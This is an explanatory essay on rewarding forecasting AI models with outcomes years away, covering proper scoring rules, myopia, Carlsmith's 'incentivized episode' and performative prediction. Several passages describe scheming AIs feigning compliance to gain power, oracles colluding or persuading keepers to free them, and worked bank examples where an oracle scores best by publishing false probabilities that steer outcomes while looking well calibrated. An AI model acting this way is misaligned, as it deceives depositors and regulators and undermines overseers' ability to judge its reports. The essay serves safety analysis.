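# Rewarding an AI's answers on outcomes years away: long horizons and influence over results

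## How a question-answering AI is trained on questions about the future

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machinery, so it affects the world only through people who read its answers and act on them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), alongside two more active designs: a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought an oracle might be useful even if its goals did not match those of its users. This was much of the attraction, because nobody knew how to give a very capable AI goals that would be safe to act on. An AI confined to answers seemed to postpone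 that problem, since people would still make every decision. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had already concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Answering questions is less passive than it sounds, which is part of the danger. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the reading group's summary, objected that a system has to select which facts to gather, how to process them and which of countless possible responses to give, and that a system that does this well is already steering towards something. Confining the AI doesn't remove the danger. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a perfect box, from which the AI can affect the world only through its answers, and pointed out that the answers themselves remain a risk. A capable enough oracle might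 talk its keepers into releasing it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) studied a less dramatic possibility that matters more for forecasting: a question-answering system can have an incentive to influence the world with its answer instead of just predicting what will happen. Whether it does depends on what its training rewards.

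### One training step

A computer can check the answer to a sum or a small programming task within seconds, but a forecast can't be checked until the result is known. Trainers can ask a person or another model whether the forecast looks sensible, or they can wait and use an outcome reward, which is a training reward computed from the forecast and the real result.

Suppose that in 2026 someone asks an oracle for the probability that a particular bank will fail before the end of 2031. Before anyone can score the answer, the question needs a resolution, meaning a time and a procedure for establishing and recording the true answer. The question might resolve "yes" if the banking regulator closes the bank or puts it into receivership by 31 December 2031, and "no" otherwise. The resolver is the person, program or data source that supplies the true answer, such as a script that reads the regulator's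 list of failed banks.

A question can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, since the bank might fail in 2028, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. In 2029, the resolved questions with this deadline would therefore all be about banks that had failed. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* when they built a test set for a forecasting model, so they kept only the questions whose original closing date had passed.

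*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training system for much shorter waits, using questions that should resolve the next day. The system draws candidate questions from 72 websites, keeps 500 a day, and asks a language model for probabilities. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day. The model receives the questions at 20:00. It must run at least one web search before it answers (so it is an oracle only in a loose sense), and the system stores the searches and the final probability. At 20:30 the following evening, a separate program for each kind of source tries to fetch the outcomes. The system doesn't score questions whose sources have published no usable result. For the rest, it records the outcome, computes the reward and uses the completed records to adjust the model's weights, the numbers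 that determine its answers. Three open-source models trained this way improved from round to round.

An easier method trains the model on past questions whose outcomes are known and hides everything published after the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. Their model saw each question once, in order of date, because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast 1,028 events, each on several dates before its outcome was known, using only the news available on each date. This produced 3,965 scored forecasts.

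These methods get a lot of training from little feedback. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls outcome rewards sparse and delayed. A single event cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. It takes many such forecasts to check whether they are calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the events happened.

### Why an honest probability earns the best score

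The usual score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took up the long-running dispute over how to grade forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and the measure now carries his name. For a yes/no question, the Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

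Brier loss = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. In tests by Turtel and colleagues, their best model averaged 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

Now suppose the bank's true chance of failing is q, and suppose that the oracle's answer goes into a locked drawer, so that it cannot affect the bank. With probability q the bank fails and the loss is (p − 1)². With probability 1 − q it survives and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

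q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The oracle's report, p, appears only in the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The second term measures the event's own uncertainty, and the choice of p doesn't change it as long as the answer stays unread.

The table shows this for a bank whose true chance of failing is 10%. Its last column uses the other common measure, the log score, which is minus the logarithm (here natural) of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The statistician Gneiting traces the log score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

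| Stated probability | Brier loss if the bank fails | Brier loss if it survives | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.346 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Both measures favour the honest 10%, but the log score penalises overconfidence more harshly. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinite log score, while the Brier loss never exceeds 1. Programmers usually avoid the infinity by setting a minimum probability, but Ye and colleagues point out that the guarantee of honesty then no longer holds exactly.

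A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition, in which S(P, Q) is the expected reward for reporting the distribution P when events follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If trainers used the plain distance between p and y instead of its square, the expected loss would be q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below one half. An oracle trained on that score would do best by reporting a 0% chance of failure for a bank whose actual chance is 10%.

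The training update can also easily undo a scoring rule's properness. In a common training method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage, which is its score minus that average, by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred. Ye and colleagues worked out that, for large groups, the update steers the model towards probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome.

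If the model's answers about the bank cluster tightly around the correct 10%, the distortion lowers the formula's target to roughly 1%, because scores under the Brier loss are about nine times as spread out if the bank fails as if it survives. Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice. With the standard method, 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Both teams therefore leave it out.

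### Myopia, per answer and per stretch of time

Safety researchers often say that an AI "cares about" something, as shorthand for saying that its choices tend to maximise it. They call an AI "myopic" if it cares about very little, in either of two ways.

An oracle is myopic per answer if it tries to maximize only the score of its current answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this crucial for one of their designs, in which the oracle must choose from a short list of permitted answers. An oracle that tried to maximize its total score over many questions might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release.

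An oracle is myopic per stretch of time if it cares only about what happens within a set period, such as the next day or month. *Open Problems with Myopia* takes the extreme case, an agent that gives no weight to later reward, and illustrates its appeal with a button that earns one point in the present round but loses ten in the next. An agent that looks ahead doesn't press it. That restraint, though seemingly sensible, has the same structure as a kind of deception that worries safety researchers, in which an AI gives up some reward during training by behaving as its trainers wish, in order to get more of what it wants once they trust it. An agent that cares only about the present round presses the button, and by the same logic has no reason to feign compliance for a later reward.

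Such an agent is hard to train, because rewarding only immediate results might produce a system that cares only about those results or one that cares about something else and happens to score well. Even an agent that does care only about immediate reward can fail to behave as intended. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes ten points from every agent that acts after round 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which round it is in, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past round 1,000, will leave the button alone purely to protect its present reward.

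On most training tasks the two kinds of myopia are hard to tell apart, because the score arrives moments after the answer. The bank question separates them because the resolver doesn't settle the score until the end of 2031, or the day the bank fails. Even if an oracle is perfectly myopic per answer, so that its only goal is its score on this one question, anything in the intervening five years that affects whether the bank fails is relevant to that goal. The period over which training pressures the oracle to optimize for consequences, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, is just as long.

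### A public answer and a late score

The people who run the oracle publish its answer about the bank to depositors at once, because depositors want to know in 2026 whether their money is safe, and a forecast released in 2032 would be too late to help them. But a depositor who reads "30%" may well move the money elsewhere, and a bank that loses enough deposits can fail for that reason alone. Researchers call this a performative prediction, meaning a forecast whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts. The calculation above treated q as a fixed number, but once depositors have read the answer, q may depend on p.

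The trainers could avoid the wait by grading the answer straight away, but they may then reward polish instead of accuracy. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model named Requiem that always received its reward soon after answering. Its trainers checked its forecasts against real events only if those events resolved within about a month. Another model judged longer-range forecasts on the spot. Requiem's forecasts for the next few weeks are excellent. Asked about an election three months away, it produces reasoning that is more polished than usual but less accurate, because polish had earned it reward on distant questions. A real model might carry its good habits over from short-range questions to long-range ones, but training like Requiem's would not correct it if it didn't.

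Checking the answer about the bank against the actual outcome takes five years, about 1,800 times the wait in the system that Han and colleagues built. By then, the model that gave the answer will probably have been out of use for years. If the trainers grade the answer in 2026, they reward it for looking right. They can reward it for being right if they wait until the end of 2031, but depositors will have had the answer all that time and may have helped bring about the result.

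## How a late reward lengthens the period an AI is trained to care about

The term "incentivized episode" comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which Carlsmith asks whether advanced AIs might scheme, by which he means perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

### Two meanings of "episode"

In reinforcement learning, trainers adjust a model according to the rewards its behaviour receives. An episode is roughly one attempt at a task. For a chess program, it might be one game. Carlsmith uses the term "intuitive episode" for a natural-looking unit of time that the trainers have picked, with a reward at the end. The oracle's intuitive episode is one question and one answer, which takes about a minute.

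The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring the action's consequences. It depends on how the training works, regardless of what the trainers call an episode. It lasts as long as a consequence can still affect an update to the model's weights. If the trainers score the bank answer and update the weights in January 2032, any effect the answer had on the bank in 2027 or 2030 counts, so the incentivized episode is five years long, even though the oracle finished its work in a minute.

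The period an AI is trained to care about can't be longer than the training itself. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January to July 2023, so no update can have penalized the model for neglecting anything more than six months ahead. By the same reasoning, the oracle that answers in 2026 is not yet under pressure to care about outcomes five years away, unless its trainers have been scoring live answers since 2021. That pressure applies to whichever model they update in 2032 using the stored answers from 2026, which will probably be a distant successor.

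The incentivized episode can also be shorter than the intuitive one. Ye and colleagues call the whole series of dated forecasts on one question an "episode". In one version of their system, the model keeps a notebook from date to date, but each forecast is rewarded only on its own score, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that helps it a week later. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, and Ye and colleagues suggest the missing reward as a plausible reason.

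A change of training method can unintentionally lengthen the incentivized episode. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game in which an agent earns a little more now if it defects but is better off later if it cooperates. They wanted the agents to care only about the present round, and ordinary learning methods produced agents that defected. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically copied the best-performing agents over the worst, the agents often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, also sometimes produced cooperators. Carlsmith reprints results for five Q-learning agents, two of which came to cooperate almost 90% of the time.

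A company that kept whichever oracle had the best five-year record would be running its own outer loop of selection. Carlsmith thinks selection by people is generally much weaker than the pressure from weight updates.

### What a training update gives credit for

Write a for the oracle's answer, y for the outcome and R(a, y) for the reward, which could be minus the Brier loss. A model with weights θ gives answer a with probability π_θ(a). The world then produces outcome y with probability P(y | a), which may depend on the answer because people read it. The expected reward is an average over answers and, for each answer, over the outcomes that might follow it:

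J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) Σ_y P(y | a) R(a, y).

The inner sum, written V(a), is the average reward for answer a over all the ways the next five years might go once a is public.

Trainers want the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest. The weights appear only in π_θ, so the gradient is Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) V(a). Since ∇π_θ(a) equals π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a), this is the same as

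∇J(θ) = E[ R(a, y) ∇log π_θ(a) ],

where the average E runs over answers drawn from the model and outcomes drawn from the world. This is the policy-gradient estimate, and it is easy to use. The trainers sample an answer, wait for the outcome, compute the reward, and shift the weights to make that answer more likely in proportion to the reward.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that each random choice receives credit for all the costs it influences, directly or indirectly. The working formula no longer contains the term P(y | a), so the trainers only need to observe what happened and don't need a theory of banks or depositors.

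But the formula doesn't take into account how the outcome came about, so a well-informed answer and one that came true because depositors acted on it get the same credit if they earn the same reward. Any effect the answer has before resolution counts if it changes the result.

Trainers subtract a baseline from the reward to make the updates less noisy. Schulman and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on things the answer doesn't influence. In GRPO the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question, all graded against the same outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that using this baseline preserves the direction of the update, but their proof assumes that the answers don't affect the outcome.

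If the operators publish one of those answers, the assumption fails, but subtracting the average cancels much of what the answer gains by making the bank's fate easier to predict, because similar answers that nobody saw score higher too. The published answer can still score above the average by moving the outcome towards its own prediction and away from the others. Trainers who sampled one answer per question and took their baseline from other questions wouldn't have this accidental protection.

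### Delay without influence

It is easy to assume that a five-year wait must by itself give an oracle a five-year plan. The algebra shows otherwise. For any two answers a and b,

V(b) − V(a) = Σ_y P(y | a) [R(b, y) − R(a, y)] + Σ_y [P(y | b) − P(y | a)] R(b, y).

The first sum compares the two answers' scores under the same distribution of outcomes, the one that follows answer a. Proper scoring rules are designed for this comparison. The second sum is what b gains or loses because the world responds differently to b than to a. If nobody reads the answer, P(y | a) equals P(y | b) and the second sum is zero, whether the question resolves tomorrow or in 2031.

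So delay alone adds no long-term incentive. An oracle asked to predict the temperature in Dallas on a day in 2031 has as little to gain from influencing the world as one asked about tomorrow's temperature, provided that nobody who reads the answer affects the thermometer reading.

The delay matters because an answer takes time to influence events. An answer about the bank will have had very little effect by the next morning, unless it starts a run. In five years it can reach depositors, lenders and the regulator, and each of them may react to what the others do. The second sum includes all of these effects.

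Current training on past events keeps that sum at zero. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions whose outcomes were already known, with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. A separate language model, which never saw the forecasts, decided how each question had resolved. The second model's mistakes added noise, but the forecaster could not influence them.

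Turtel and colleagues note that, on average, their reward training teaches the model to assign the highest possible probability to the real outcomes. This equivalence holds only while the second sum is zero. It would fail if trainers applied the same procedure to published answers, even if the code stayed the same. They did not test feedback from a deployed forecaster.

Using one of the learning methods that passed Krueger and colleagues' test would not help either. In their game, the benefit of cooperating arrived in the next round's reward, which the update for the present round did not use. In the bank example, an answer's effect on whether the bank survives is part of that answer's own reward, so any update that learns from outcomes must include it.

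Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that anyone whose oracle gives public answers should prefer questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer being known. They also warn against splitting an answer between several oracles unless the trainers can settle each oracle's reward before asking the next. Otherwise the oracles might collude, each giving a part that is harmless alone. With five-year questions, trainers following that rule could get only one part every five years. A practical forecasting service would have thousands of unresolved answers in circulation at once, many of them about the same banks.

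### Why discounting doesn't shorten the episode

An obvious remedy is to make late rewards count for less. The standard tool for this in reinforcement learning is a discount factor, which multiplies the reward once for each unit of time that passes. Language-model training seldom uses it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that the factor is typically 1, meaning no discount, when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. Time in that setting is also measured in the agent's steps, so five years spent waiting for a bank to fail wouldn't reduce the reward.

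Suppose the trainers do discount by the calendar, multiplying the reward by 0.999 for each day of delay. After five years, or 1,826 days, about 16% of the reward is left. Every possible answer's reward shrinks by the same factor, so the answer that gained most from its influence on the bank still scores highest. The updates are smaller, but many optimizers rescale updates by their recent size, so even that difference may largely disappear.

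A harsher discount doesn't change the ranking either. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, about one hundred-millionth of the reward remains, so the oracle learns practically nothing from the question, neither how to influence the bank nor how to forecast its failure. In a mixture of questions, nearly all the learning would come from those that resolve within weeks.

This argument assumes the reward arrives on a fixed date, but the bank question resolves "yes" on the day the bank fails. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss and the oracle has answered 90%. If the bank fails, the undiscounted reward is 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, the oracle gets about 0.69 for a failure after one year and 0.16 for a failure on the last day. If its answer can affect the timing, it can get more than four times as much reward by moving the failure from the last day to the end of the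 first year.

Whether discounting favors earlier or later outcomes depends on whether the AI's score is a reward or a penalty. Ye and colleagues use the Brier loss as a penalty, and a discounted penalty is smaller the later it comes. If an oracle had given a bank a 10% chance of failing and the bank was bound to fail, the oracle would do better the later the bank failed.

Discounting from the resolution date also spoils the scoring rule for an answer that nobody reads. A failure can settle the score early, while survival always settles it at the deadline, so failures carry more weight. Take a bank with a true 10% chance of failing, and suppose that any failure would come exactly halfway through the period, when 40% of the reward survives. The report with the lowest expected discounted loss is

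(0.1 × 0.40) / (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 0.22.

The oracle would do best by saying 22%. Trainers can avoid both problems by giving every reward on 31 December 2031, even for a bank that failed in 2028. The discount is then the same for every answer and every outcome, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

### Month-long episodes and goals that outlast them

Carlsmith considers what would change if trainers used month-long episodes, with updates that depend on an action's results 30 days later. He begins with a model that wants only reward within the episode. Such a model isn't a schemer, but a longer episode makes it behave more like one. It would have an incentive to support an attempt to take control of the reward process if that would bring it reward within the month. Few such attempts could succeed within a five-minute episode, but many more could within a five-year one.

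A month-long episode still puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith's extreme example is the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, which can't affect any training update made on Earth. If a model gave up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies, training would penalise it just as it would in a five-minute episode. A schemer that cares about later outcomes avoids this penalty because it keeps earning reward during training.

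The incentivized episode is the period over which training rewards results, but a model may learn a goal that extends beyond it if that goal earns the same reward. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. Its goal could become getting coins within ten minutes or getting coins forever, and both goals might score equally well. He compares this with human evolution, which has had only a few billion years to select for anything, yet has produced some people who plan for the next trillion years.

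Carlsmith thinks longer episodes probably make such long-term goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them will have more practice in thinking about distant consequences and will understand them better, so it will already have more of what a long-term goal requires if one appears. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model that cares about the next year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes. He admits that he can't justify it, and it isn't obvious to him that "five minutes" is simpler to learn than "a month".

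Long-term goals might also appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that start out seeking reward, or something close to it, and drift towards more ambitious aims while they work. The drift might need to happen in only one copy, because that copy could pass the new goal to others through shared memory or continued training. An oracle that keeps nothing from one question to the next would give such goals fewer chances to develop and spread, however long its episodes are.

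Trainers can keep the episode short by grading an answer on its predicted consequences. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have already happened when the model is updated, so by his definition a grade given in 2026 on what an expert expects by 2031 leaves the incentivized episode short. But the trainers may still be teaching the model to aim at 2031. Carlsmith thinks this could be riskier in one respect than waiting for the results, because predictions give a less clear signal. A supervisor might judge that a model's plan will make the company successful in three years but have no idea whether it will also do a lot of damage to others. A reward given three years later could take that damage into account.

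An oracle can answer long-term questions without having long-term goals. Carlsmith describes an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion, and argues that it could still help someone make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The person would need to recognise good suggestions that they couldn't have come up with themselves. This approach would suit many kinds of work, but it is especially hard to apply to forecasting, because hardly anyone in 2026 can tell by looking at a probability for 2031 whether it is a good one.

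### Can a model learn anything from rewards this late?

A model might not learn the behaviour that a late reward favours. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. Publishing the answer and scoring it in 2031 makes the incentive to influence the bank present, and the policy gradient reveals it. But if the oracle receives too few rewards, it may never pursue the incentive.

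There are good reasons to expect few late rewards. Carlsmith says "there isn't enough time" to train an AI on many year-long attempts to maximise a company's profit. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) judged that waiting for events to resolve was too slow, so they built about 52,000 training questions from old news articles. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes even waits of weeks or months as too slow.

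The rewards that do arrive are noisy. Chandak and colleagues point out that yes/no questions often reward bad reasoning, because a guess has an even chance of being right. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for getting close to the correct number. For a second copy, Levy treated the correct number as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and graded the model against the draw. Levy rewarded a third copy only for tidy formatting.

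Levy ran the experiment twice with different random draws. The model graded on chance outcomes had results closer to those of the model graded on correct answers in one run, and closer to those of the model graded on formatting in the other. Two runs of a small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that how much a model learns can depend on luck in the outcomes. Levy got better results on real events by training on current market prices, which are less noisy than outcomes and available immediately.

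There is stronger evidence that models learn slowly from sparse rewards in general. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that a model made no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems when rewarded only for the final result, but did improve when rewarded for partial progress. The difficulty there was that the model had to get through a long chain of reasoning before earning any reward, whereas a five-year forecast can be a few lines long, and the wait comes after the model has finished.

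The bank example shows roughly how much data a learner would need given this noise. If the true chance of failure is 10% and the oracle predicts 10%, its Brier loss will be either 0.81 or 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose one way of answering would lower the expected loss by 0.0025 by influencing depositors. A learner would need more than 70,000 similar questions answered each way to distinguish that effect from luck at two standard errors. Gradient training doesn't run significance tests, but the same noise affects it.

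Noise makes slight influence much harder to learn than accuracy. An oracle that moves from 5% to the correct 10% also lowers its expected loss by 0.0025, but trainers can grade both answers against the same outcome. This removes most of the noise, so about 580 questions are enough. Trainers can't do this for influence, because depositors read only one answer and the bank has only one history. Larger influence is easier to detect. If an answer could lower the expected loss by 0.05, fewer than 200 questions for each of the two answers would show it.

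The usual reply is that the model doesn't have to learn from five-year rewards, because it can apply habits learned on questions that resolve quickly. The best evidence for this comes from Chandak and colleagues, who tested their model on yes/no questions about events up to 2028. Nobody could yet score those forecasts, so the team checked whether they were consistent, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. One check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one. Training made the forecasts more consistent overall, but the size of the gain is unclear because the main text gives improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, while the table in the appendix gives 15% and 4%. On the check involving opposites, the model did worse after training.

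Other results are mixed. The same training improved the model's calibration on general knowledge and science questions, which suggests that some habits transfer well beyond the training task. But when the team trained a model only on questions with short written answers, it got no better at yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so a change of format was enough to prevent transfer.

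Distance in time also makes forecasting harder. In the simulated worlds of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), the average Brier loss of a selected group of models rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Training can help, at least over weeks. Ye and colleagues compared training on several forecast dates per event with training on one, and found the largest gain, 0.072 on their version of the Brier score, in forecasts made more than 14 days before the outcome. Within three days of the outcome, the gain was 0.017. But the training included early forecasts, so these experiments don't show that skill at short range carries over to long range by itself.

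Lessons from short-term questions might not carry over to longer ones. Arun's imaginary model Requiem, for example, forecasts well a month ahead but merely sounds good at three months. A model like that cares only about rewards that arrive soon, so it would be indifferent to the bank if the question resolved in 2031. Questions that resolve quickly might teach a different model to maximise its score, whenever the score arrives. That model could work out that influencing outcomes helps from a description of how its trainers will score it, without needing thousands of five-year rewards.

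Which habit carries over probably depends on the quick questions the model was trained on. A model trained only on temperatures and other things it can't affect has never been rewarded for influencing an outcome. But if it was trained on live questions about share prices, and traders read its answers, it may have gained a good deal of reward by moving those prices, and it could apply the same habit to the bank.

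## How an answer can change the outcome it is scored on

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast that carried enough authority and so change the result. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the problem with him. A forecast can make the result it predicts more or less likely. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that looks wrong in hindsight, largely because the authorities acted on it.

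In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic, because a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. On a graph of the bank's actual chance of failing against the chance the oracle announces, the curve can't start below 0% or end above 100%, so if it has no gaps it must meet the diagonal line on which the two chances are equal. A forecast at any point where they meet is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate once you count its own effect on the world.

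If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the regulator rescues the bank whenever the oracle announces 50% or more, and otherwise lets it fail. Every possible answer is then wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning, describes a case like this in which a model retrained on the latest results flips between 0 and 1 for ever. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) later showed that a forecaster that can randomise can always make its forecasts match outcomes on average, even with jumps. The oracle could toss a coin for each bank to decide whether to announce slightly less or slightly more than 50%. About half the banks would then fail, as the forecasts implied, but the coin tosses would have decided which ones.

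### The bank when depositors read the answer

Let q(p) be the chance that the bank fails once the oracle has published the probability p, and suppose that the relationship is a straight line:

q(p) = c + s·p.

Here c is the chance of failure if the oracle announces 0%, which may differ from the chance if it had said nothing. The number s measures the forecast's influence. If s is 0.4, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the bank's actual chance of failing by four points. Real depositors' response probably isn't linear, since they might ignore a forecast of 5% and panic at 30%, but the linear version is enough to show how the incentive works.

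The formula for the expected Brier loss is the same as for an unread answer, with q(p) in place of q:

(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)) = c + (s − 2c)p + (1 − 2s)p².

The oracle can now lower the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), by choosing an answer that makes the bank's outcome more certain. The accurate answer is the fixed point, where p = c + s·p, so p = c/(1 − s). The table compares this answer with the one that has the lowest expected loss.

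| c | s | Accurate answer | Expected loss | Best-scoring answer | Actual chance of failure after it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 0.090 | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.090 | 5% | 9.5% | 0.088 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.090 | 0% | 6% | 0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.222 | 100% | 95% | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 20% | 0.160 | 25% | 19% | 0.156 |

With no influence, the oracle does best by answering honestly. With s = 0.4, it does better to announce that the bank cannot fail. This reassures depositors and cuts the actual chance of failure from 10% to 6%, so the loss falls by a third although the answer is false. With s = 0.85, the oracle does best by announcing that the bank is certain to fail. Depositors react, and the chance of failure becomes 95%, whereas an accurate forecast would have left it at two in three.

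Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of scoring well *learning*, which is fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, which is moving the world to where it is easier to predict. These correspond to the two sums in the earlier comparison of a pair of answers. Suppose the oracle in the bank example, with s = 0.4, changes its answer from 10% to 0%. If the chance of failure had stayed at 10%, the expected loss would have risen from 0.09 to 0.10, so the new answer is worse in terms of learning. But the new answer also lowers the chance of failure to 6%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.04, for a net reduction of 0.03.

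If an answer has any influence on the outcome, some other answer nearly always has a lower expected loss than the accurate one. As the announced probability rises past the accurate answer p, the expected loss changes at the rate s(1 − 2p), where s measures the answer's influence. This rate is zero only if s is zero or p is exactly 50%. When s is positive, the oracle lowers its expected loss by exaggerating, or moving its answer further from 50%.

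Perdomo and colleagues analyze a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and their formulas also apply to the bank. If the accurate answer is μ/(1 − s) away from 50%, the best-scoring answer is μ/(1 − 2s) away, as long as s is below one half and the result stays between 0% and 100%. For an accurate answer of 10% and s = 0.1, the distance grows from 40 points to 45, so the oracle would announce 5%.

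In the last row of the table, a higher forecast tends to make the event less likely, perhaps because the regulator reads it and steps in when the number is high. The oracle gains by overstating the risk. It announces 25% when the accurate answer is 20%, and the extra attention lowers the actual chance to about 19%. Perhaps nobody would object to that outcome, but the regulator is still acting on a number that the oracle inflated.

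An accurate answer can even have the worst possible score. If c = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the accurate answer is 50%, with an expected loss of 0.25. Every other answer has a lower expected loss, and for 0% and 100% it is only 0.10. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can match outcomes on every reasonable test and still have the highest loss of any forecasts in the comparison, because they explain none of the variation in what happens.

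It would be hard to catch the oracle by checking its record. If it announced certain failure for a hundred banks with c = 0.1 and s = 0.85, about 95 of them would fail, and it would look like an excellent forecaster. About 67 would have failed if it had forecast honestly, and about ten if it had announced 0%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected after one model's deployment do not generally show how another model would have performed. To find out, someone would have to publish different answers about similar banks and wait.

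The accurate answer is also hard for outsiders to work out. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, warns that unless we understand the structure of the world very well, we have no idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie. In the bank example, with c fixed at 0.1, the accurate answer is 20% if s is 0.5, 50% if s is 0.8, and 100% if s is 0.9. An analyst who slightly misjudged how nervous depositors were, putting s at 0.8 when it was 0.9, would get the accurate answer wrong by fifty points.

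By the rough test used earlier, a learner would need about 127,000 questions answered each way to detect the gain over honesty in the second row of the table, but only about 500 with s = 0.4 and about ten with s = 0.85. A model trained on rewards that arrive years late might therefore never learn to distort its answers slightly, but quickly learn to give answers that set off runs at fragile banks.

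### Why influence tends to grow with the wait

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of outcomes, so the theory doesn't cover how s depends on the time to resolution. The case for expecting s to grow with that time is that, as argued earlier, reactions to a forecast take time and feed on one another.

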